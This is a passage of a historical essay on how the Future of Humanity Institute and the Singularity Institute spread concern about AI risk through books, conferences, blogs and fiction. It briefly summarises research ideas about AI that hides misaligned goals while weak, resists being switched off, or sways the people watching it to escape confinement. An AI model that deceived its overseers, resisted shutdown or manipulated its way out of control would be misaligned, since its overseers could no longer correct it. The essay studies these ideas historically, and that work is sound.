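Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008, two weeks before FHI's conference of the same name. Bostrom and Ćirković edited the book, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword. It had 576 pages, according to FHI's web page for the book. Its contributors wrote about subjects including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. Most of them were not specialists in human extinction, but each knew about something that might cause or nearly cause it.

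This was a good way to get around the shortage of referees. An expert on asteroid impacts could write about asteroids without having a view on AI, and readers who respected that chapter might be more willing to read the one on AI. But the book's wide scope could also easily leave readers thinking of AI as one remote danger among many, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it was among the most serious.

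The conference ran from 17 to 20 July. The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) hoped it would "increase academic interest in this neglected area". FHI launched the book at a wine reception on the first evening, and many contributors gave talks over the next three days. FHI's provisional programme listed 21 talks, including two by Yudkowsky. One was about thinking rationally about the end of the world, and the other was the only talk specifically about AI.

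FHI also asked the participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was 19% for human extinction from any cause and 5% for extinction caused by a superintelligent AI. FHI described the survey as informal, and the guesses came from people who had chosen to spend several days discussing catastrophes. Many of the participants stayed the day after the conference for a workshop on government policy, which FHI recorded in *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

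The event was academic, but *New Scientist*, CNN and *The Scotsman* covered it, so FHI got some of the publicity that the Singularity Institute wanted from its Summits, though this was only one conference.

### Yudkowsky's chapters

Yudkowsky contributed two chapters, drafts of which he had put online in 2006. The first, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", reviews psychologists' experiments on how people misjudge probabilities and large numbers. In one, researchers asked different groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky suggests that people's concern about billions of deaths may be just as badly out of proportion. He applied published research to a new subject, much as Bostrom had with observation selection effects.

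The second chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is his case for Friendly AI. He argues that people wrongly imagine an AI as a kind of person, when possible minds vary far more than human ones. He says self-improvement might also speed up suddenly, as a nuclear pile does when each fission triggers more than one other. He distinguishes technical failure, in which a system does not do what its makers intended, from philosophical failure, in which they intended the wrong thing. His example of technical failure is a story about a neural network that the army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

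Invited chapters go through a different kind of review from journal articles. Referees can keep an article out of a journal, and many journals reject most submissions. The editors of a volume have already chosen their authors, and they comment on the drafts themselves. A university press normally asks outside readers to review the volume too, but they have hundreds of pages to consider and are unlikely to reject a chapter that the editors want. A reviewer in *Nature* called the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information", which was fair but could give readers too much confidence in any one chapter.

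This difference probably decided the matter for Yudkowsky. He had no degree and cited little academic work in his writing on AI, and a journal would have struggled to find a referee who knew about Friendly AI and was not his friend. Bostrom, who had known him for years and was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, could judge the chapter himself and lend it the credibility of an Oxford editor. The chapter's publication is therefore better evidence of Bostrom's opinion than of what AI researchers thought, though this does not make the chapter any worse.

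Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cite Yudkowsky's chapter in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009), the standard textbook in the field. They report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while allowing for flaws in their own designs and for the machine's continued learning. This takes up a few lines near the end of a book of more than a thousand pages, but a great many students used that book. In the first edition, in 1995, Russell had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded, so the chapter probably gave him something to cite rather than a new concern.

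Elsewhere, much of the chapter's early use came from people close to the two institutes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", another invited chapter, for a Cambridge handbook. Bostrom cited the 2008 chapter in *Superintelligence*, and an abridged version of the chapter appeared in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

### Writing *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had planned a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew it and became a separate book over about five years. He circulated an early manuscript at the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. A study group at FHI discussed the work as it progressed, and members of the group turned some of the ideas into separate papers.

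Some of the central arguments reached journals first. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. He also argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with quite different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with nearly any goal. In another paper that year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could stay safe by isolating an AI and only letting it answer questions.

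FHI's conferences also helped. In December 2012 it hosted one for researchers trying to build AI with general, human-like abilities. Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, asked the attendees and three other groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040. Bostrom could now cite a survey as well as his own judgement, although only 170 of the 549 people approached had replied, and some of the groups were likely to be optimistic about progress.

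MIRI also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of the book in 2013 alone, according to Muehlhauser in MIRI's review of its research that year. It planned to promote the book and write a reading guide, because Muehlhauser thought the book was a unique opportunity to interest more researchers. So although Bostrom wrote it while working at FHI, the most successful academic publication on AI risk was partly the work of MIRI, which had relied on outreach.

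Oxford University Press published the book in July 2014. Bostrom first considers how machines might come to surpass people, and how fast. He treats the speed as the effort going into making a system more intelligent, divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the system starts contributing to its own design, the effort may rise sharply, and one project might gain a decisive lead. He then argues that a machine with the wrong goals might behave well while it was weak, because this would serve those goals, but only until nobody could stop it. Most of the rest of the book is about how to prevent this, by limiting what the machine can do or by giving it better goals.

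Much of the book is dense, but Bostrom opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. They go off to find an owl's egg before anyone has worked out how to tame one. Ough attributes the book's success partly to his gift for storytelling.

### Reviews and readers

Reviewers generally took the book seriously even when they were not convinced. *The Economist*'s reviewer thought that Bostrom had to build a lot of speculation on plausible conjecture, but that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking even if it seemed remote. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was more critical in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that Bostrom assumed too readily that great intelligence would bring almost unlimited power, and that giving a machine acceptable ethics might be easier than Bostrom supposed. GiveWell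 had complained in 2010 that many people treated the subject as absurd, but neither reviewer did.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. According to the University of Oxford, it had sold more than 250,000 copies and was available in 31 languages by the end of 2020. The university also said the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people", but that is about the number of views Bostrom's TED talk had on two sites, 4.8 million on one and 2.2 million on the other. Some people must have watched the talk twice or stopped halfway, and watching it is not the same as reading a difficult book.

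Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that people needed to be "super careful with AI". Bill Gates endorsed it too. Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the topic. The book may not have changed their minds, however. Musk had already told a television interviewer in June, before it came out, that AI might be dangerous.

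The best evidence that *Superintelligence* changed an important reader's mind comes from Karnofsky, who had held back from supporting the Singularity Institute in 2011. In 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, he published an essay on subjects he had changed his mind about and named the book as one of the reasons he now took the risk from AI so seriously. He had no need to flatter Bostrom, and his earlier doubts are on record. By the time of Oxford's second case study, Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI. The book was only part of the cause, since Karnofsky gave other reasons as well.

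FHI's claims of influence on government are harder to assess. After Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, the committee recommended more money for doctoral places in AI and said applicants for research funding should show they had thought about misuse. The second recommendation is close to FHI's concerns. But many witnesses with no interest in superintelligence would have asked for the first, and training more doctoral students might well speed up AI.

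### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI's long-term risks. Leading researchers from universities and companies attended, and many attendees signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research the same month, and FHI's researchers won part of it.

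The conference came six months after *Superintelligence*. The book must have made the subject easier to raise with people who had read it, but it did not necessarily lead to the conference. Sandberg, who had good reason to credit FHI with the conference, says only that FHI participated. The Future of Life Institute began in March 2014, before the book came out, and in May the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in the *Independent* that AI might be the last great event in human history.

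FHI's earlier academic work may have mattered as much as the book. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had written the *Nature* article with Bostrom in 2005. Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, had contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Russell gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy of AI that FHI hosted in September 2013. All three could have arrived at their concerns independently of FHI, but it had been working with some of them for years before it had a bestseller.

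The attention also had effects that Bostrom may not have wanted. In December 2015 Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, which promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit and later became a leading company in the race to build it. They had several motives, and it is unclear how much the book contributed. But persuading ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and dangerous carries an obvious risk that they will decide to build it first.

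### Publication or outreach

Bostrom produced *Superintelligence* as an academic book. He developed the arguments over several years, tested them on other researchers, put some through peer review and published the book with a university press. Its effects were more like those of successful outreach, because the readers who made the most difference were businessmen and donors.

Oxford counted *Superintelligence* as both research and outreach. In the second case study, the university lists the book first among the research on which the impact rests, then gives the book's sales and celebrity endorsements as evidence of impact. In the summary of the same document, it says Bostrom "summarised" his academic research in the book, which would make it more like outreach. Sandberg lists FHI's popular science books and adds that one could argue *Superintelligence* belongs among them.

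Comparison with popular coverage makes it easier to see what the academic form contributed. In April 2013 a BBC News article about FHI's work on extinction was the most-read story of the day, with 1.2 million readers, several times the number of copies *Superintelligence* sold in six years. There is no sign that the article influenced donors or AI researchers as the book did. An article can make people curious, but someone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars needs the whole argument, including replies to objections.

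Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book about the same danger, also came out in 2014. He worked at FHI, but MIRI published the book, and it was far less successful than Bostrom's. The comparison is not a fair test of academic publishing, because Armstrong's book was much less substantial and MIRI could not market it as Oxford University Press could. Bostrom's storytelling also mattered, as did his timing, since machine learning was advancing quickly by 2014. But Oxford's name probably helped get reviewers and busy readers to open a long book on a subject many of them would have laughed at a few years earlier.

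## Holding public conferences

While FHI was establishing itself in academic journals, the Singularity Institute put much of its effort into the Singularity Summit, a public conference held every year from 2006 to 2012. A Summit could present the Institute's ideas to several hundred people in a weekend, but it is hard to say what most of them did afterwards. The two best-documented results both came from speakers. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote a long paper on the singularity, and the founders of DeepMind found their first major investor.

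### The programme

The Singularity Institute's best-known event, the Singularity Summit, was first held at Stanford University in May 2006. The main attraction was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books had popularized the word "singularity". Bostrom, FHI's director, also spoke. Later Summits usually had about 25 speakers over two days. The dates below come from Timelines Wiki, and the talks come from MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which has the programmes for all seven years.

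| Date | Place | Talks closest to AI risk, judging by title | Some other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Bostrom on AI and existential risks; Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion | Nanotechnology, self-driving cars |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Yudkowsky on Friendly AI; Stephen Omohundro on self-improving AI | Financial markets, virtual worlds |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | None | Personal genomics, robots and unemployment |
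| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion; Yudkowsky on biases and giant risks | Longevity, quantum computing |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | David Hanson on characters and Friendly AI | Regeneration in mice, animal intelligence |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI | IBM's Watson, economic stagnation |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Luke Muehlhauser on the singularity's promise and peril | The history of violence, viruses |

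Judging by talk titles, AI risk took up a small part of most programmes. Titles are only a rough guide to content, though, and speakers may also have discussed the danger on panels. Kurzweil appears in all seven programmes and Yudkowsky in five.

The mixture made some sense because few people in 2006 would have crossed the country to hear about Friendly AI, but many wanted to hear Kurzweil. Someone who came for a talk on longevity might stay for Yudkowsky's. The Institute also invited people likely to disagree with it. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against human enhancement, spoke in 2006. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2007 that the singularity would be a period rather than an event, and the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008.

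Some speakers presented new research. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of FHI described a study of 257 predictions about AI that he had done with Kaj Sotala, by then at the Singularity Institute. According to the Institute's newsletter, which Maloney (2012) reposted in full as *December 2012 Newsletter*, people tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s. As far as Armstrong and Sotala could tell, experts did no better than anyone else.

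### Attendance, staff and donors

MIRI puts regular attendance at over 800. In December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, announced a visit from the Institute's staff. The announcement put attendance at about 1,000 and listed *TIME*, *Wired* and *The New York Times* among the outlets that had covered the event. Both figures seem to come from the organisers, who had an interest in reporting high attendance, but they are close enough to each other to be believable.

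The Summits took up a considerable amount of the Institute's small staff's time. Amy Willey was their executive producer from 2010 to 2012 while she was also the Institute's chief operating officer. It is less clear whether ticket sales covered the other expenses. The Summits are unlikely to have lost much money, since the Institute had a small budget and kept holding them.

The Summits do not explain how the Institute won its most important supporters. Its two best-known donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both gave money before they spoke at one. In the winter before the first Summit, Thiel led a fundraising drive that matched up to $100,000 in donations, and he joined the board of advisors that February. Tallinn helped to match another $125,000 around the end of 2010 and first spoke at a Summit the following October. Speaking at the Summits may have kept both men interested, and the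 events may have brought in smaller donors.

### David Chalmers's paper

Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, spoke at the New York Summit in October 2009. The following year he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", nearly sixty pages long, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He writes in its opening note that the invitation to the Summit spurred him to think further about the subject. His account is credible because he wrote it within about a year of the event and had little reason to flatter the organisers.

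Chalmers spoke on simulation and the singularity, and in the paper he asks whether people could safely test a very intelligent machine by building it inside a simulated world with no connection to the real one. They could watch how it behaved and then decide whether to let it out. Watching would create a connection, though. If the machine can affect what its observers see, it may be able to influence what they do, and a simulation that nobody could observe would be useless. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a similar problem in their 2012 paper on isolating an AI.

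In 2012 the journal published a symposium of 26 responses, followed by a reply from Chalmers. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, doubted that machines improving machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, discussed how to confine an AI. At least five of the contributors (Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber) had already spoken at Summits. The symposium also included people who had not spoken at one, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz.

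The Institute could now cite a leading philosopher. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) lists Chalmers's paper among earlier discussions of its question, alongside work by Alan Turing and John von Neumann. Chalmers also spoke at the spin-off conferences held in Melbourne from 2010 to 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Summit*.

Chalmers might well have written something on the subject eventually without the Summit's invitation. He writes in the same note that the ideas had interested him as a student and that he had first heard of "the singularity" in 1997. His doctoral supervisor, Douglas Hofstadter, had spoken at the first Summit. Chalmers also had ties to FHI. Its report on 2008–2010, which *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* quotes, named him first among its distinguished academic visitors, and he thanks an audience at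 Oxford for discussion. But he had known of the idea for twelve years without publishing a paper like this one, and he wrote it soon after the Summit, so the invitation probably made a real difference to when he wrote it and perhaps to whether he did.

The episode also complicates the contrast between publication and outreach. By inviting one well-chosen speaker to a public conference, the Institute helped to produce the kind of journal debate it had lacked. Chalmers remarks in the paper that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the Institute's own workshops.

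### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Summit in August 2010. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. Legg talked about how to measure intelligence. DeepMind's podcast page, *Demis Hassabis*, links to Hassabis's talk.

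Accounts of what happened offstage rely on people's memories. Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), tells the story. According to the blog Millicosm's *Book Review*, the founders had gone to America to look for money, and Legg, who already knew people in these circles, brought Hassabis to the Summit. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

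Hassabis has tended to emphasise his preparation. In the version he gave *The New York Times*, retold in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he went to a party at Thiel's home knowing that Thiel loved chess. He remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis said he had been preparing for that meeting for a year.

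These accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and the chess could have held Thiel's attention. The amount is also fairly certain. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile of the company, reports that Thiel contributed £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Other details have been exaggerated. Tallinn, who had not taken part in the first round, corrected a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund invested in the next two rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

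If Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, he would presumably have found a way to do so without the Summit. However, few investors in 2010 would have put money into a company that openly meant to build AGI, and Thiel soon became less willing. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history explains that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. A delay of a year or two might therefore have mattered a good deal. The Summit seems to have given DeepMind's founders an easy way to reach one of the few people likely to fund them.

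It is much less clear whether the Institute should have been pleased, because its conference had helped to fund a company that was trying to build the kind of machine the Institute feared. DeepMind's founders were also worried about the danger. Legg said in 2011 that AI was his top risk for the century, and when Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis bargained for a committee to oversee how Google used the technology. Millicosm's review judges that plan a complete failure and describes the founders as the team that began the AI race.

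Thiel had different worries from the Institute's. *DeepMind and Google* reports that he said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was the singularity taking too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. If the Institute's arguments had not made him cautious after more than three years of supporting it, a weekend of mixed talks probably did not make newcomers in the audience cautious either.

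Other people on the Summit programmes later became important. Max Tegmark spoke in 2011, though he had written with Bostrom long before. Chris Olah appeared in 2012 with a group of young people whom Thiel was funding, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Without testimony like Chalmers's, it would be unwise to credit the Summit with either career.

### Several kinds of singularity

Part of the trouble was that the word "Singularity" had several meanings. In a talk at the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought that used it. Kurzweil's school held that technology advances along smooth, accelerating curves, so one can predict roughly when machines will reach a given level. The novelist Vernor Vinge thought that once minds more intelligent than ours existed, people could no longer predict the future at all. The third idea, from the mathematician I. J. Good, was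 the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. The Institute cared mainly about Good's idea, which was the basis for its work on Friendly AI. Kurzweil's and Vinge's views are also hard to reconcile, since they disagree about whether people can predict the future.

A journalist writing a single article could hardly be expected to distinguish between these kinds of singularity. MIRI is proud that the 2010 Summit featured in a *TIME* cover story. The February 2011 cover advertised the year in which "man becomes immortal". This was Kurzweil's kind of singularity, and it may have led many readers to think the whole subject was about living forever.

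Other coverage was less friendly. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such ideas, described a closing panel in 2009 with Thiel, Yudkowsky and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey as about "no particular topic". The moderator opened by asking the panellists when they realised they wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky replied that it had never occurred to him not to save it. Supporters might have found this inspiring, but an AI researcher deciding whether to take the Institute seriously would have learned nothing from it about the problem.

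The Institute's leaders themselves came to doubt the audience. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of its outreach that its early appeals to the public had selected for interest in future technology rather than ability to reason well.

### FHI's smaller meetings

FHI's events look much smaller than the Summits. Its report listed three for 2008–2010: a workshop on cognitive enhancement, a symposium on its ethics and policy, and a meeting about governance in a turbulent world. A commenter on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* thought the Summits seemed much more successful. Another replied that the Summits were meant to spread a message to a popular audience, while FHI's events were academic conferences, and the first commenter agreed that they might not be comparable.

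They were right to drop the comparison. Many people attend an academic workshop to present their own work or criticise someone else's, and a good workshop may lead to papers or an edited volume. Twenty people who can referee a paper on extinction may be worth more to a new field than 800 who have enjoyed hearing about it. But a workshop of twenty philosophers will not usually put a founder in touch with an investor. FHI's meetings were not always more relevant, either. Its two on enhancement had little to do with extinction, and even its 2008 conference on catastrophic risks covered little about AI.

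MIRI's experience in 2013 is a further reason not to rely on head counts. That year its staff gave six talks for general audiences, and Muehlhauser guessed from memory that they drew about 195 people in total, perhaps a quarter of a Summit's attendance. About 50 of them were at the Effective Altruism Summit, where the audience already knew some of the background. MIRI knew of donations that resulted from the talks there, but had no specific evidence that the other talks had helped its mission beyond keeping it in touch with existing supporters. It was early to judge, and such effects are easy to miss, but the composition of the audience seems to have mattered more than its size.

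The Institute also took part in academic meetings. Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research, organised the 2008 and 2009 conferences on artificial general intelligence. FHI hosted the 2012 conference in the series, where the Institute awarded the computer scientist Bill Hibbard a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI. This must have cost far less than a Summit, and it reached people who were trying to build artificial general intelligence.

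### The sale to Singularity University

In 2012 Singularity University offered to buy the Summit. Despite its name, it was a training organisation for business leaders and entrepreneurs, based at a NASA research park in California, and Kurzweil was its co-founder and chancellor. In the middle of the year the Institute decided to negotiate, and the two sides announced the sale on 6 December.

Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org (Singularity University, 2012). The Institute had to find a new name but would still help produce the Summit in some later years. Muehlhauser explained that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help the Institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Neither side announced the price. According to the Singularity Institute's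 *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team" and so could not pay for daily operations.

MIRI later stated that it would have kept running the Summits if Singularity University had not bought them. Its decision to do less outreach also depended at first on the sale going through. The Institute apparently thought the Summits were worth holding, but worth less than what Singularity University would pay for them. Since the Institute had only a handful of staff, the time freed by the sale may have been worth nearly as much as the money.

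According to Timelines Wiki, some supporters welcomed the chance to focus on research, while others feared that the wider interests of the new owner, Singularity University, would dilute the Summit's attention to the long term. Singularity University planned to organise the event around its eight subjects, which included energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. AI and robotics together made up one subject.

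No Summit took place in 2013, and by the end of that year Singularity University had not scheduled the next one. It later used the name for its own events in other countries. The encyclopedia article *Singularity Group* lists a Singularity Summit Spain in Madrid among the company's 2024–2025 events. The article also mentions a $32 million investment in the company in 2018 and faculty complaints that year about its focus on profit.

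## Recruiting through essays and fiction

The Summits attracted many people who already liked future technology. Yudkowsky wanted people who could follow a long argument about it, so from 2006 he wrote about how to reason well, first in essays and later in a Harry Potter novel. He expected some of these readers to judge the case about AI fairly when they reached it. This approach seems to have brought the Singularity Institute more useful people than its direct appeals did, though the evidence is weaker than its staff sometimes suggested.

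### The case for an indirect approach

In its early years the Singularity Institute argued about AI with anyone who would listen. Yudkowsky wrote in *And Say No More Of It*, an early 2009 post, that he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the singularity and "it just wasn't getting traction". The technology enthusiasts who turned up gave replies that had so little to do with his basic arguments that Muehlhauser later compared them to free association.

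Yudkowsky's alternative was to teach people to reason well and then try to recruit some of them. Rationality was already widely respected, so people would be prepared to listen. Teaching it also gave supporters something to do, since very few people could do research on Friendly AI but anyone could organise a meeting or hand out leaflets about clear thinking. He compared these supporters to a lawyer who works in a soup kitchen for an hour. The lawyer's fee for that hour could have hired five people, but someone who has served the soup is more likely to keep donating.

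Yudkowsky was open about his ulterior motive. He thought the plan would only work if he cared about the community of reasoners for its own sake and accepted that most of them would never join his cause. A commenter objected that nobody can fully serve a stated purpose while also making choices for the sake of another. Yudkowsky seems to have thought this was true of perfect reasoners, but that ordinary people can do worse at a goal by aiming straight at it. To protect the new site, LessWrong, he asked for a ban on discussing Friendly AI there for the first two months.

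MIRI later called this kind of work indirect outreach. It spreads skills and ideas, such as reasoning skills or effective altruism, that prepare people for the case about AI risk, whereas direct outreach presents that case to a general audience.

### Inferential distance

The theory behind this approach was that most people were too many steps away from the argument to follow it. *Inferential Distance*, a reference page on LessWrong, defines the term as the number of steps or concepts two people need to share before one can get a particular point across to the other. Yudkowsky had introduced the idea in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He argued that our ancestors lived in small bands where everyone had the same background knowledge, so someone who found an oasis only had to say where it was. People therefore still expect to be one step away from each other, and when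 an explanation fails, the speaker thinks the listener is stupid and the listener thinks the speaker is crazy.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but his advice does not depend on it. He gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This may persuade a physicist, who knows how much simple explanations have achieved since Newton, but it sounds like a rather weak argument to someone who has never learned that history.

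The argument about AI needs more background than that. To see how a very intelligent machine might kill everyone while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, people have to think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Such a machine would not necessarily realise that killing people is wrong. People who assume that kindness comes with intelligence find this hard to accept, so it helps to know some evolutionary theory. Humans care about each other partly because this helped their ancestors to survive and raise children, and a machine has no such ancestors.

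The listener may then suppose that the machine would reject foolish instructions. But whatever it used to judge its instructions would also be part of its program, and there is no separate person inside to overrule it. The listener needs to understand this before it makes sense to ask which instructions would be safe. Even an instruction that sounds good, such as "Make people happy," could lead a machine to drug everyone.

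Each of these steps can be stated in a minute, but a reader may need much longer to believe it. Yudkowsky covered nearly all of them in the Sequences, through essays on subjects like evolution and the nature of minds that people could enjoy without caring about AI.

Some supporters thought the Institute exaggerated the difficulty of persuading people. In *MIRI strategy*, a 2013 LessWrong post, a critic argued that MIRI's top priority should be a short, non-technical document, tested on strangers and improved until it was as persuasive as possible. The critic had accepted the danger after about 20 minutes of conversation and had persuaded other people in less than an hour. Muehlhauser replied that the organisation had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that it might take 1,000 pamphlets about wells in Africa, or 100,000 about self-improving AI, to get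 five people to do something useful. The numbers were only illustrative, and he agreed that a short paragraph from I. J. Good had convinced him.

The failure of one pamphlet is weak evidence. As another reader pointed out, Yudkowsky's failure to persuade many people in 2001 did not show that he would fail in 2013. *Superintelligence*, published the following year, partly supports the critic, because Bostrom made the case about AI directly and helped to change Karnofsky's mind. But a long book can supply the missing background as it goes along, which a pamphlet cannot do. Many readers probably did need the intermediate steps, but it is less clear that they needed general training in rationality first.

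### The two blogs

When *Overcoming Bias* opened in November 2006, a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described it as part of FHI. A few dozen people wrote for it, but according to its *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there. By his own account he writes extremely slowly in a formal style, and he says on his website that he found he could write much faster in a blog format. He wrote a million words in three years, which he would not have done in academic papers.

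In early 2009 he moved to LessWrong, which hosted copies of many of his old posts and let readers contribute their own. Any registered user could comment, and users voted on posts and comments. A user needed 20 points to publish on the main site, where each vote on a post was worth ten. Most readers would not see a comment once its score had fallen to minus three.

FHI's share of the credit is clearer for *Overcoming Bias* than for LessWrong. Sandberg counts the blog as notable outreach by FHI and calls it a seed for LessWrong. This is fair up to a point, since FHI gave the blog a respectable institutional affiliation. But FHI did not pay research associates such as Hanson, whose salary came from George Mason University, and none of the organisations that the blog listed as supporters paid anyone to write for it.

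In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky (2009) told readers that FHI had brought them the site, but that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed anything on it. A commenter on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* described FHI's contribution as an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on the older blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Sotala did not know exactly what FHI had done and counted LessWrong as the Singularity Institute's achievement. That seems right, since Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences while the Singularity Institute was paying him. FHI deserves a small share of the credit for LessWrong and a larger share for *Overcoming Bias*.

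By the end of 2010 LessWrong had had over a million unique visitors. Many must have read one page and left, and such counts can include the same person more than once if they use different computers. Even so, this was a large audience for an organisation whose papers from 2008–2010 had received one citation between them when Sotala checked. He thought the Sequences might well have had more impact than all the articles from both institutes together, but he could not find a way to measure it.

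Some readers responded in measurable ways. When Yudkowsky finished the Sequences, one reader started to write a thank-you note but decided to give the Institute $30 instead. In a comment on *The End of Sequences*, the reader urged others to donate too, in return for what they had gained from 21 months of posts.

### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

Yudkowsky's fan fiction reached people who would never have looked for essays on reasoning. He published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The story is about 660,000 words long and free to read online.

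In this version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor of biochemistry, and Harry has grown up on science and science fiction. When he learns that magic exists, he wants to find out how it works. On the train to school he gives Hermione a puzzle from a famous experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and that she can test as many other sets of three as she likes before guessing the rule. Most people suspect a rule such as "going up by two" and only try sets that fit it, like 8, 10, 12. The answer is always yes, so they become more confident. The real rule is that the numbers must be in increasing order, and they would find this out only by trying a set that breaks the rule they suspect.

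Later Harry persuades Draco Malfoy to investigate why wizards seem less powerful than they used to be. Draco believes that marrying non-magical people has weakened them. Before they collect any evidence, Harry makes him list the other explanations and work out what they would expect to see if each were true. The results convince Draco that a belief his family has taught him all his life is false, and he is furious. The story shows how much it can hurt to use the method, which textbooks rarely do even when they describe the method just as well.

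Hardly any of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is about AI, but Yudkowsky published it under the pen name "Less Wrong" and used chapter notes to tell readers about the Sequences and, later, about workshops. Near the end, he left Harry in a trap and said he would publish a shorter, sadder ending unless readers found a way out within 60 hours, which they did. This was probably an unusually good way to discover which readers liked working on hard problems together.

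The novel was extremely popular. By November 2012 it had 18,911 reviews on FanFiction.net, the largest fan fiction site, or about 19 a day since it started, while the leading *Twilight* story had 24,163. When a member of the Institute's staff called the novel the most-reviewed work on the site, other LessWrong users soon found romances based on *Twilight* with more reviews.

The novel was also fairly expensive for the Institute. MIRI described it as Yudkowsky's private project but kept paying him while he took time off from its work to write new chapters. In early 2011 he earned $80,000 a year, more than any other employee.

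In 2013 MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. The paperback stops in the middle of chapter 17, so readers who wanted to continue had to go to that chapter online. Muehlhauser noticed that it got many more visits than the chapters around it, and estimated that 100–400 people a month were coming from the paperbacks. The upper figure looks too high. Over a year, it would mean 4,800 people from little more than 2,500 books, so many copies would need to have had several readers. At 100 a month the total would be 1,200, or nearly one for every two books, which would still be remarkably good for a free book.

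### From reader to colleague

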